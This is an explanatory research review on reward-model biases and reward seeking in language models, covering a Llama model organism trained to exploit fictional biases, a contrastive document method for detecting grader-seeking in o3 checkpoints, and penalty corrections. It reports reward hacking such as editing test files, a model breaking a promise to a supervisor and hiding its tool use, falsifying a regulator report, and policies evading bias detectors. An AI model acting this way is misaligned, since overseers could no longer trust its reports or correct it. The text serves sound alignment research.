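| Answer | Told to maximise reward | Biases exploited | Reward | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Chocolate, decimal places, population, film | 4 | Better answer |
| B | Yes | Chocolate, decimal places, film | 3 | Better answer |
| C | Yes | Chocolate, decimal places | 2 | Not used |
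| D | Yes | Decimal places, film | 2 | Not used |
| E | No | Decimal places | 1 | Worse answer |
| F | No | None | 0 | Worse answer |

The researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring ones, so DPO would make A and B more likely relative to E and F. Most cooks would prefer F, but it has the lowest score because the reward doesn't measure how good the recipe is.

Answer A got its fourth point for mentioning Lebanon and then giving its population. The grader looks for opportunities in the answer as well as in the prompt, so an answer can create one by bringing up a new subject. The reward may therefore also favour rambling answers, although the table lists no such bias.

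In this example, the model wrote both of the better answers with instructions and both of the worse ones without them. This was probably common in the real data, since the researchers found that the instructions made the model exploit more biases. DPO then teaches the model to write, without instructions, the kind of answer it wrote when told to maximise reward.

### Testing biases that training never rewarded

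If the model had learned a separate habit for each rewarded feature, it should not exploit a bias that training never rewarded. To test this, the researchers held out five biases, which the model had read about but was never rewarded for exploiting. That left 46 trained biases out of 51. The post counts 51 at this stage rather than 52, probably because one belongs to the third stage. The researchers also removed any training data in which the grader found that a held-out bias applied or could have applied.

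The researchers then tested all five held-out biases and five of the trained ones. For each bias, Claude wrote 100 questions that gave the model an obvious chance to exploit it in a way any reader would find strange. For the bias about sports teams, for example, a question might be how many players are on a cricket team. The model answered each question once, and a language model judged whether the answer exploited the bias.

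DPO made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more often than the documents alone had. The result for the held-out biases matters more, because training never rewarded those features. Højmark and colleagues describe a similar result in the original study, in which models that learned what reward models score highly then behaved accordingly.

The test has some weaknesses. With 100 answers per bias, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Pooling the five held-out biases reduces this to about four points, but five is a small sample, and other biases might have given a different result. The judge also used the same classification instructions as the grader in training. If the grader misclassified some harmless phrasing as a bias, DPO would have taught the model to use that phrasing, and the judge would have counted it as exploitation.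 This is less of a concern for the held-out biases, because training did not reward them.

Sheshadri and colleagues do not report a useful control, which would be to train the original Llama on the same pairs of answers without first training it on the documents. If the held-out biases became just as common, the documents could not be the explanation. That seems unlikely for a bias as specific as adding chocolate to recipes. But a model that had simply learned to give worse answers might stop telling people to see a doctor, whether or not it had read that reward models penalise this advice.

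### Why supervised fine-tuning gave the opposite result

The researchers also trained a copy of the document-trained model with supervised fine-tuning, using only the high-scoring answers from the DPO data. This copy exploited the trained biases more often than the document-trained model had, but exploited the held-out ones less often. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference, since the two training sets published on the project's Hugging Face account, auditing-agents, each contain about 63,300 rows.

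Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the cause may be an imperfect filter. Suppose asking about favourite sports teams is a held-out bias. The filter should remove every answer that includes this question, and also every answer about sports that could have included it but didn't. If the grader is better at detecting the question than at detecting where it could have been asked, some sports answers without the question will remain. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on answers that discuss sports without asking about teams.

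A simplified calculation shows why these leftover examples would affect the two methods differently. Let t be the probability that the model exploits a trained bias in its answer, and h the probability that it exploits a held-out bias, and assume that the two are independent. Take a leftover example in which the better answer exploits only the trained bias and the worse answer exploits neither. Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the better answer:

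log t + log(1 − h)

The first term grows as t rises, and the second grows as h falls, so this example trains the model to exploit the trained bias and to avoid the held-out one. DPO instead raises the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities:

[ log t + log(1 − h) ] − [ log(1 − t) + log(1 − h) ] = log( t / (1 − t) )

The terms with h cancel. DPO also measures each log-probability relative to the starting model, but this only subtracts a constant. The missed opportunity therefore doesn't push h down.

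Nothing in this calculation raises h either. Sheshadri and colleagues propose that the contrast between the answers teaches the model a general rule, to exploit whichever biases apply, and that this rule extends to the held-out biases. If so, the change inside the network that raises t must also raise h.

The grader's instructions make the filtering hypothesis more plausible. The grader is supposed to include every bias that had an opportunity, but also to be conservative and skip borderline cases. Skipping those cases would leave in the data the kind of example the hypothesis requires. Sheshadri and colleagues could test this by having people check a sample of the remaining data or by repeating the supervised fine-tuning with a stricter filter, but they report neither.

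They also conclude that DPO may be more effective than supervised fine-tuning at giving model organisms a hidden objective. But if the filter caused the difference, supervised fine-tuning might generalise just as well on properly filtered data. The comparison would then show that DPO tolerates this kind of error, a useful but narrower finding.

### New biases stated in the prompt

The model had read about all the held-out biases during the first stage, so it could have learned to do the things on a particular list without learning to do whatever reward models favour. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers tested it on biases it had never encountered in training.

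The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models prefer some feature, such as bullet points or certain words. They then asked a question about a different article and checked whether the answer contained the feature. In other versions, the article attributed the same kind of preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. This comparison is necessary because reading about bullet points may make a model use them regardless of who is said to like them.

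After training, Llama's use of features that reward models supposedly preferred rose only slightly relative to its use of features attributed to others. The confidence intervals largely overlapped, so the increase could be noise. In the original Haiku model, the gap between the two kinds of features had grown by 11 percentage points over training. As an invented example, a model might start out using bullet points 30% of the time when the preference is attributed to a reward model and 28% when it is attributed to a mathematician, then use them 45% and 32% of the time after training.

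The weak result suggests that Llama may have learned to exploit the biases described in its documents rather than reward-model biases in general. It may also have doubted the article or failed to connect it with a question on another topic. Højmark and colleagues avoid stating a grader's preferences in the prompt for related reasons. They expect models to disbelieve implausible claims there, and a capable model may recognise such a claim as a test.

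The larger effect in Haiku suggests that the test can detect this kind of generalisation. However, the two models differed in both their original training and the method that taught them to exploit biases, so it is unclear which difference caused the larger effect. Reinforcement learning may teach a more general rule than DPO, or Haiku may have been better at applying information from one article when answering a question about another.

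### An internal feature with more than one meaning

The tests above measure only what the model writes. Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for signs of a shared mechanism inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text on which it is active. The company Goodfire had trained the autoencoder on the ordinary Llama model.

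The researchers ran the trained model on the prompts from the DPO data, measured each feature at the token that marks the start of the model's reply, and examined the 20 features with the highest total activity. One of them, feature 30277, was active where the model exploited a bias in its answers by putting a country's population in brackets, adding needless decimal places, recommending a film, encouraging the user to vote or formatting a contrast as a list. It was also active on the training documents where they mentioned the Oxford study and where they described the biases.

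Sheshadri and colleagues take this as evidence that the model produces these varied behaviours through a common mechanism, which it has linked to the information it was given about reward models. A shared mechanism would fit the held-out result, since it could extend to biases that training never rewarded.

But in the original Llama, before any of this training, the feature was already active mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, and on text about machine learning and AI. The documents are about machine learning, so the feature might have responded to them even in the original model. Populations and decimal places also look somewhat like technical text. Film recommendations and encouragement to vote do not, so the feature's activity on them is better evidence that it came to represent something about the biases.

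The researchers also chose feature 30277 by inspecting 20 candidates, and they did not test whether it affects the model's behaviour. They could do this by suppressing the feature and checking whether the model stops exploiting biases. Højmark and colleagues cite a similar experiment on Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic steered the model's internal activity away from a representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. Without such a test on Llama, feature 30277 could help cause the model to exploit biases or just be a by-product of the text that results.

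### Asking the model what it learned

A model that has adopted an aim might be able to describe it. When a user asked the DPO-trained Llama model why it gave probabilities as both percentages and odds, it answered that this was "a common trait among many AI language models" and came from a bias in the reward models used in training. The model could therefore connect its habit with the documents, at least when asked.

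That answer also raises the possibility that Llama is imitating other models. Højmark and colleagues wrote their own training documents to describe only what graders reward, not how models respond, because a model that reads about other models' behaviour may copy it. If the documents in the replication describe language models that put chocolate in recipes, Llama may have learned that this is how language models behave. It would then exploit the held-out biases regardless of what a reward model favours, and a preference stated in a news article would have little effect on it.

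Direct questions to the finished model don't help to decide between these explanations. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked the replication model and the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B Instruct a series of yes/no questions. The true answer for the replication model was yes to 11 of the questions, but it said yes to only three. The ordinary Llama, which had none of the special training, said yes to four of the same 11. It claimed to have the objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly, which the replication model denied. The replication model's denials are unsurprising after the third stage, but its admissions also mean little, because it claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world.

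One of the model's three correct answers was that it would exploit a new reward-model bias if told about one in the prompt, but it hardly did so in the test with news articles.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make such reports more reliable. They trained hundreds of copies of Llama to have known behaviours, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy describe its own behaviour. Asked 100 general questions, the replication model reported 16 of the 52 biases with this adapter and two without it. Of the 16, 15 were trained biases and one had been held out of training.

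With the adapter, the model never reported trying to raise its reward-model score, as we would expect if it had learned a collection of behaviours with no common aim. But Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter on models that each had one behaviour to report, so the adapter may not be suited to finding a single aim behind dozens of behaviours. The model's report of a held-out bias is also ambiguous, since the model could have been repeating something from the documents.

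Cooney and colleagues argue that conditioned responses are hard to rule out in open-weight models that, like this one, don't write out their reasoning before answering. Such a model may have learned to produce certain outputs for certain inputs without holding a belief that explains them. The simplest version of this explanation is unlikely here, because training never rewarded the model for the responses in the held-out test. The test doesn't rule out that the model learned to associate the documents' descriptions with its own answers.

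### Learning from documents and learning from examples

The replication used both documents and example answers, so it is hard to separate their effects. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious model called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents reporting fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way.

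With both methods, every trained model showed its behaviour more strongly than the untrained Llama did, so descriptions alone can change how a model acts. However, these documents described the model's own behaviour, so a model could act on them by playing the part of PRISM-4. The documents in the replication described what reward models favour, and the model had to take the further step of acting on those preferences.

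The models trained on documents admitted their behaviours more readily and were easier to audit than those trained on conversations. An automated investigator that could only chat with the models identified the hidden behaviour in 40.2% of its attempts on one group of document-trained models, and in about 34% on the corresponding conversation-trained models. The gap was much wider with some other tools, including one that had the models continue plain text outside any conversation, which is close to how the document-trained models had learned.

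An auditing method that works on the replication model may therefore work less well on a model that acquired a similar flaw in ordinary training. *AuditBench* also warns that narrow fine-tuning may alter a small and easily interpreted part of a model's internal activity, which could make feature 30277 unusually easy to find.

Document training can also fail to change the intended behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. They wanted to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of misconduct begins to misbehave more widely. The documents did not prevent it. Evidently, training a model on many documents that make a claim does not ensure that the claim will determine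 how the model generalises from later training.

The replication required less of the documents. DPO rewarded the model for acting on 46 of the biases it had read about, so the documents only had to supply the content that the model drew on when it generalised to the other five, and did not have to change its behaviour on their own.

### How this training differs from ordinary preference training

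The held-out result shows that a model can read descriptions of reward-model biases, earn rewards for exploiting some of them, and begin to exploit others. The experiment was not designed to measure how often this happens in ordinary preference training, and several of its features made the outcome much more likely.

Llama was trained on documents about each bias before it received any rewards, so it did not have to discover the biases itself. An ordinary policy receives scores without an explanation and has to learn by trial and error that chocolate raises them. Real models may also encounter text about reward models in pretraining, since many public papers discuss biases towards length or flattery, but those papers are a tiny part of the training text. In the replication, the documents made up the whole first training stage and agreed with one another.

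The researchers also told the model to seek reward when it generated most of the answers. An ordinary policy starts by writing answers to help the user, and answers that exploit a bias may be rare at first. According to the amplification formula, a rare feature can take a lot of optimisation pressure to become common. The instructions avoided this problem because they led the model to write many answers that each exploited several biases.

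The replication also computed its reward by counting exploited biases instead of using a reward model. It gave no points for accuracy or usefulness, so the policy could score higher only by exploiting more biases. This made the common pattern in the rewards easy to learn. A typical reward model gives most of its points for qualities that people want, so a policy trained on it can raise its score by giving better answers. In that kind of training, a small bonus for chocolate would be mixed in with much larger differences in quality.

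Despite these aids, the model is still useful for checking audit methods, which requires only a flaw whose cause is known. But to estimate the risk in ordinary training, researchers would need to remove the aids one at a time. They could sample all six answers without instructions, or score them with a real reward model that had a small added bonus for each of the 46 trained biases. They could also mix the documents into a much larger body of unrelated text. If the model still exploited the held-out biases after all three changes, it would be much more plausible that ordinary preference training could produce the same behaviour. If it stopped after one of them, researchers would learn which condition the generalisation depends on.

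## Testing whether behaviour follows beliefs about the grader

The experiments on Llama, the model trained on fictional biases, could not establish whether it acted on a belief about reward models or had only learned a collection of behaviours. A more direct test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a method for doing this, called contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning. They train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as the user, prefers the opposite. They train a second copy of the same model on documents that swap the two preferences. They then give both copies the same tasks and measure how much their behaviour differs.

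Reading a model's written reasoning is simpler than testing its behaviour, but it misses some actions aimed at the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, however, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without any mention of a grader.

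Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was also unreliable. GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Its answer alone would suggest that it wasn't seeking reward, but its reasoning clearly showed that it was.

### Why one authority is not enough

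Many of the tests measure whether a model writes list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, or ordinary for-loops. A model may write more comprehensions after reading documents that say graders reward them. This could be because it infers that users want them too, which is the belief transfer described earlier, or simply because the documents mention them.

Højmark and colleagues found that belief transfer spoiled their early experiments. They had trained separate models to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, then used documents to change what each model believed about one authority at a time. Each model changed its code by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' reasoning showed that they applied beliefs about one authority to another. For example, a model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU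 law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. The experiments therefore failed to identify which authority each model was trying to please, even though the researchers already knew.

Describing the grader and users as having opposite preferences removes most of this ambiguity. The table shows what to expect if one copy reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other copy reads the reverse.

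| What guides the model | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed habit | Usual rate of comprehensions | Usual rate of comprehensions |
| Beliefs about users | Fewer comprehensions | More comprehensions |
| Beliefs about the grader | More comprehensions | Fewer comprehensions |

Both copies read about both styles, so any effect of merely mentioning comprehensions should largely cancel. A difference between the copies would rule out a fixed habit as the whole explanation. If they behave the same way, the model may have a fixed habit, but it may also give the two authorities equal weight or fail to recall the documents while writing code.

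### What the documents contain

Besides the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, the researchers included EU law as a control, because they expected it to matter least to a model writing code. They wrote a description of a fictional world for each authority and each preference. In one, a "Digital Code Clarity Act" makes a coding style compulsory across the EU. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. Each copy of the tested model trained on two of these sets, a total of 9,200 documents and about 20 million tokens. The researchers matched the sets' lengths to within about 500 tokens, so that neither authority would have more influence just because the model had read more about it.

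The documents leave out how language models respond to these preferences, so that the tested model has no behaviour to imitate. Swapping the preferences between the two copies would not have revealed imitation, because if only the articles about graders showed models complying, imitation alone would make both copies appear to follow the grader. The researchers checked every world description by hand and revised the generation process to keep out examples of how models respond.

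A model also has to use the information. In early experiments, models could answer direct questions about the implanted preference but often ignored it when they wrote code. The researchers therefore left out ordinary web text, which others mix into this kind of training to keep models from bringing up the implanted facts everywhere. Even so, models seldom recalled the documents in some test environments.

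### Measuring the gap

Let f be a feature such as using comprehensions, G the grader and D the opposing authority. R is the share of a copy's valid answers that have the feature. The measure is

gap = logit R( G prefers f, D prefers not-f ) − logit R( G prefers not-f, D prefers f ), where logit(R) = log( R / (1 − R) )

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logit is the log-odds used in the mixed-pair bias statistic, and it keeps very common or very rare features from looking insensitive. A rise from 45% to 54% and a rise from 1% to 10% are both nine percentage points, but the first changes the log-odds by 0.36 and the second by 2.4. If k of n answers have the feature, the researchers set R to (k + 1) / (n + 2), which keeps the logit finite when a copy always or never uses the feature.

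The researchers' most striking result comes from applying this measure to honesty. In a test called Broken Promises Coding, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming task, but to get access it must promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. The researchers compared two copies of the model. One had read that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had read the reverse. They made this comparison with an early and a late checkpoint from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

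| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | −0.41 − (−1.15) ≈ 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 1.90 − (−2.31) ≈ 4.2 |

At the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high when the model believed that the grader rewarded completing the task. At the early checkpoint, they were about twice as high. Each rate comes from roughly 300 attempts, so chance variation between attempts cannot explain a difference this large.

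The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read the documents, so the 87% afterwards does not show that the documents taught it to lie. Nearly all the change came from the other copy, which became honest after reading that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents also said the leadership wanted the task done. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke their promises far less often than the original model had. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty made both copies more honest in general, which would lower both rates more than it would change the gap between them.

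In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model stopped honestly. It made the promise, used the tool, and did not tell the user. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to a regulator. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

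### Checking the method on models with known aims

The o3 results cannot show that the method works, because nobody knows in advance what o3 was trying to do. To test the method, the researchers used the three models mentioned above, which they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. All three were versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers put the original model in a workspace whose files contained conflicting preferences, told it which authority to serve, and kept the attempts in which it did so. They then removed the instruction and had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that authority were its own goal. Finally, they used supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten attempts to produce the three models.

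On a set of 100 short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models. When the researchers set the grader against users, for example, the two copies of the grader-pleasing model differed by 81 percentage points in how often they used comprehensions. The results on three other coding tests agreed, except that the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on all three tests, with average log-odds gaps between −0.1 and −0.5 (negative values favour the grader).

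Højmark and colleagues attribute this result more to the model than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and separate checks showed that the user-pleasing model had learned its aim less robustly than the other two. Training moved the gap towards users, but not far enough to change its sign. This explanation is reasonable, but if one of three models with known aims can have a gap with the wrong sign, a single measurement of a small positive gap in an unfamiliar model is weak evidence that it values the grader above the user.

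The documents about the grader may be more believable than those about users, which would push every gap in the grader's favour. Comparisons between checkpoints of the same model are safer. The researchers argue that believability cannot explain a change between two checkpoints, because both were given the same documents. This holds as long as the later checkpoint isn't more sensitive to how believable a document is.

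Each reported rate also comes from a single training run. To estimate how much rates vary between runs, the researchers repeated one setting five times on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with a different sample of documents each time. The final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. The true variation could be larger, because any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents and the researchers used an earlier version of their training recipe, but it would have to be far larger to explain the difference between 87% and 9%.

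### The trend over o3's training

Honesty matters in its own right, so a model may have many reasons to change its behaviour after reading about it. The researchers therefore also chose features that nobody has a strong reason to prefer. Besides comprehensions versus loops, these were single versus double quotation marks and "defensive" versus "offensive" error handling. Defensive code catches an error and returns a fallback value, while offensive code stops as soon as an error occurs.

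The four authorities make six pairings, so testing three features in two directions required 36 trained copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, or 144 in total. The researchers tested each copy on 14 sets of coding tasks and averaged the gaps. The gap rose between the early and late checkpoints in all three pairings that included the grader. In the other three, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, it stayed flat or changed comparatively little. Later checkpoints therefore had not simply become more responsive to every authority they had read about.

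The average combines uneven results. The rise was clear on the short Python tasks and in the broken-promise test, but smaller on programming exercises that the model solved over several steps and on tasks that combined coding with a moral dilemma. In some of those comparisons, the change was uncertain or slightly negative. The researchers don't know why, though they suggest the model may have recalled the documents less often in these settings.

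The gap could also rise because later checkpoints recall the documents more often, even if the model favours the grader no more strongly. Suppose a checkpoint recalls the documents in 20% of its attempts and, when it does, sides with the grader 80% of the time. Its two copies then differ by 0.2 × (80 − 20), or 12 percentage points. If a later checkpoint recalls them in 60% of attempts and still sides with the grader 80% of the time when it does, the difference is 36 points. The pairings without the grader don't rule this out, because a model that sides with users and leadership equally often would show no gap between them, however well it recalled the documents. Højmark and colleagues investigated better learning of the documents, longer reasoning and several other explanations, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

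They think reinforcement learning with an outcome-based reward is the main cause, because working out what the grader rewards earns a high score on almost any task. The trend is consistent with this, but it comes from one training run of one model and doesn't show which parts of the run were responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which is the kind of method needed to find out.

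### Reward-hacking training

A more specific prediction is that training a model to exploit its grader should make it more sensitive to what it believes the grader wants. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on programming tasks with unit tests. It rewarded any solution that passed the tests without checking how, and both models learned to edit the test files.

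Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models and to the originals. On the short Python tasks, they averaged the difference in the use of comprehensions over the three pairings with the grader. For gpt-oss-120b, the average difference rose from 33 percentage points before the reward-hacking training to 86 afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. This agrees with Redwood's own impression that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b.

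It seems more likely that the increase came from something broad the models had learned about satisfying graders than from a narrow habit. A model that had learned only to edit test files would probably not switch between comprehensions and loops after reading about a grader's preferences. The documents never mentioned the exploit, and both copies of each reward hacker began with the same training.

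It is less clear whether exploiting the tests was necessary. The original models had not received Redwood's reinforcement learning, so the comparison combines the effect of learning to cheat with the effect of more training on graded code. The o3 trend suggests that training on graded tasks might be enough. A useful control would be a third version, trained for just as long on the same problems but with test files it could not edit. The result for Kimi K2.5 may also be small for a reason unrelated to its aims. The documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, and a model from another company has no particular reason to defer to either.

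According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. The model still refused to help with a terrorist plot in ordinary conversation, but it would help when the researchers told it that the task was graded and made the grader visible. The experiment changed whether a grader seemed to be present, not what the grader preferred, so a learned habit of cheating on anything that looks like a graded task could explain the result without any belief about the grader's wishes.

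### An attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3

Outsiders cannot repeat the o3 experiments, because OpenAI has not released the checkpoints. They can try the method on Olmo 3, a family of models that the research institute Ai2 released in November 2025. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes the release as covering the entire process of building the models, with results traceable to the training data. The published checkpoints include versions before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check provides the score.

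*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the work on these models during ARENA, a training course in AI safety research. Like the original, it uses synthetic documents to teach the model what the grader and another authority prefer, and compares checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear, which vigji calls good news for Olmo's alignment. vigji published the code, the documents, the trained adapters and all the evaluation outputs, so others can check the result.

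The simplest interpretation is that RLVR did not make Olmo 3 a reward-seeker, which is plausible because its training differed from o3's. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO before RLVR, and DPO may have mattered. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often the model mentioned that it was being tested. The rate increased substantially during supervised fine-tuning, collapsed during DPO and rose again during RLVR. About three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled it in the 32-billion-parameter model. So RLVR made Olmo more likely to mention being tested, but a model can notice a test without caring what the grader wants.

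The grader does not seem to explain why Olmo differed from Redwood's models. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* reports that Olmo's reward for programming came from running test cases against its solutions, much like the reward in Redwood's experiment. But Redwood's models had learned to tamper with their tests. If Olmo could raise its reward only by writing better programs, it would have had less to gain from distinguishing what the grader rewarded from what the user wanted.

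The method may also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues needed many rounds of adjustment to their documents and training recipe before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up. Olmo 3 is less capable than o3 and may have been worse at applying what it had read. Olmo 3 was also trained with adapters, while the o3 experiments updated the whole model. This difference is a less likely cause, since the gpt-oss-120b experiments used adapters too.

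A positive control would help decide between these explanations. Someone could train Olmo 3 to please graders, as the researchers did with gpt-oss-120b, and then apply the same documents. If the gap appeared in that version but not in the ordinary one, the original null result would be much stronger evidence that RLVR had not changed Olmo's aims. If it appeared in neither, the documents or the training recipe would need more work.

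### From code graders to reward models

None of the graders in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues is a reward model fitted to human preferences. The grader in their style documents is an automated code checker. The reinforcement learning behind the o3 checkpoints focused on capabilities, where graders mostly check whether a task succeeded. The reward-hacking models learned from unit tests.

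The behaviour in the style experiments resembles unprompted bias insertion, such as adding chocolate to onion soup. In another transcript the researchers selected, a late o3 checkpoint had read that the grader liked single quotes and that OpenAI's leadership liked double quotes. It recalled the grader's preference and used single quotes throughout, which did not improve the program. Evidently, a model can add a useless feature because it believes a grader rewards it. This does not show that training against an ordinary reward model makes a policy do the same, and there are reasons to expect a weaker effect.

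A policy can earn the full reward from unit tests by guessing their contents correctly or by finding and reading the test file, so attending to the grader is useful across many tasks. A reward model, however, has no list of criteria to find, and a policy can usually score well by learning what users like, without representing the reward model separately.

However, coding tasks may be a poor test for this kind of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF could be more aware of what earns reward in conversation than when writing code.

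The method could be adapted to test whether preference training makes a policy respond to information about the reward model or only gives it a fixed habit. Researchers would save a policy before and after training it against a reward model, then make two copies of each version. One copy would be given text stating that reward models score lists higher while users prefer paragraphs, and the other would be given text stating the opposite. If training had produced only a fixed habit, lists might become more common, but the two copies would use them equally often. If it had made the policy respond to information about the reward model, the gap between the copies should be larger after training than before. Lists would be a better first test than chocolate because an ordinary policy already writes both lists and paragraphs, so a change in either direction would be easy to detect.

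## Correcting the reward, the data and the model

When a single reward causes a habit, developers can drop that reward, as OpenAI did with the one that favoured goblins. A biased reward model is harder to repair because the same network that rewards chocolate also rewards clear instructions. Developers can correct its scores, retrain it on better comparisons, or adjust the language model already trained with it.

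### Taking points away from the feature

The most direct correction subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that have the unwanted feature. If the penalty is too small, training still makes the feature more common, but if it is too large, the policy avoids the feature even where the starting model rightly used it. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest correction that stops the increase. They choose the policy closest in KL divergence to π*, the ideal result of training on the uncorrected reward, from all the policies that show the feature no more often than the starting model does.

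The result is stated for agreement with a user's false belief, but the same algebra covers any yes-or-no feature, including chocolate. A policy's answers to a soup prompt depend on how often it uses chocolate, and on which recipes it favours among those with chocolate and among those without. The constraint applies only to how often it uses chocolate, so the closest policy keeps the preferences of π* within each group and lowers the share of chocolate recipes to its starting value. Subtracting λ from the reward of every recipe with chocolate does exactly this, because it multiplies all their weights by the same factor, exp(−βλ).

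Without a penalty, training multiplies the odds of chocolate by m₁/m₀, the ratio of the average of exp(βr) with chocolate to the average without it. With the penalty, the multiplier is exp(−βλ) · m₁/m₀. Setting this to 1 gives Theorem 6:

λ = (1/β) · log( m₁ / m₀ ), or zero if m₁ is smaller than m₀

If chocolate adds a constant δ points to the reward, m₁/m₀ is exp(βδ) and the right penalty is δ. In the earlier example, where βδ = 3, training raised the share of chocolate recipes from 1% to 17%. With a penalty of δ, the share stays at 1%.

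When the bonus varies between answers, the penalty depends on the optimisation pressure. In the earlier case where every agreeing answer scored 1 and a few excellent corrections scored 5, the tilt towards agreement was 0.95. The formula gives a penalty of 0.79 points at β = 0.5, 0.09 at β = 1 and none at β = 2. A developer who subtracted the measured tilt would overcorrect at all three settings.

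The formula also requires a separate estimate of m₁/m₀ for every prompt. Shapira and colleagues consider this impractical at scale and unlikely to generalise well to new prompts, so they also derive a single penalty that holds the average rate steady across a set of prompts. The rate can still change on individual prompts. Suppose β = 3, half the prompts ask for soup and half for salad, chocolate initially appears in 1% of each, and the reward model gives chocolate a one-point bonus in soup only. A shared penalty of about 0.78 points keeps the overall rate at 1%, but chocolate rises to 1.9% in soups and almost disappears from salads.

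### What a penalty needs from its detector

The calculation so far assumes that the detector recognises chocolate every time. Suppose it catches a random 80% of cases. At βδ = 3, the chocolate recipes it misses still gain a factor of 20, so the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20, or about 4.8, and chocolate rises from 1% to about 4.6% of recipes. A larger penalty barely helps, since even one large enough to eliminate every detected case would leave chocolate at 3.9%. At βδ = 5, the same detector with the original penalty of δ would leave it at 24%.

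Training also makes the detector less accurate, because it favours the recipes the detector misses. In the first example, the detector misses 20% of chocolate recipes before training and 83% afterwards. A developer who used the detector to monitor the policy would see the detected rate of chocolate recipes fall from 0.80% to 0.77%, even though the true rate had more than quadrupled.

Real detectors may do worse, since their mistakes are rarely random. If a detector misses chocolate whenever a recipe uses the word "cacao", the policy can learn to write "cacao". Shapira and colleagues expect a similar problem with agreement. A model can convey agreement through which points it mentions, and agreement is hard to distinguish from neutrality. They suggest using a language model as the detector, training a small classifier, or fitting a linear probe, which reads a feature from a network's internal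 activations.

The penalty for agreement should also apply only when the user is wrong. Detecting agreement doesn't determine whether the user is wrong, so developers need a separate check of the user's claim. Similarly, a penalty for including chocolate would have to exempt responses to users who asked for brownies.

In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement signal from the reward. According to Shapira and colleagues, this made the answers chosen by best-of-N sampling less sycophantic. That is evidence that a penalty can work, but best-of-N only chooses among answers the model already writes. Reinforcement learning can also change how the model writes, so it has more ways to produce agreement that a detector misses.

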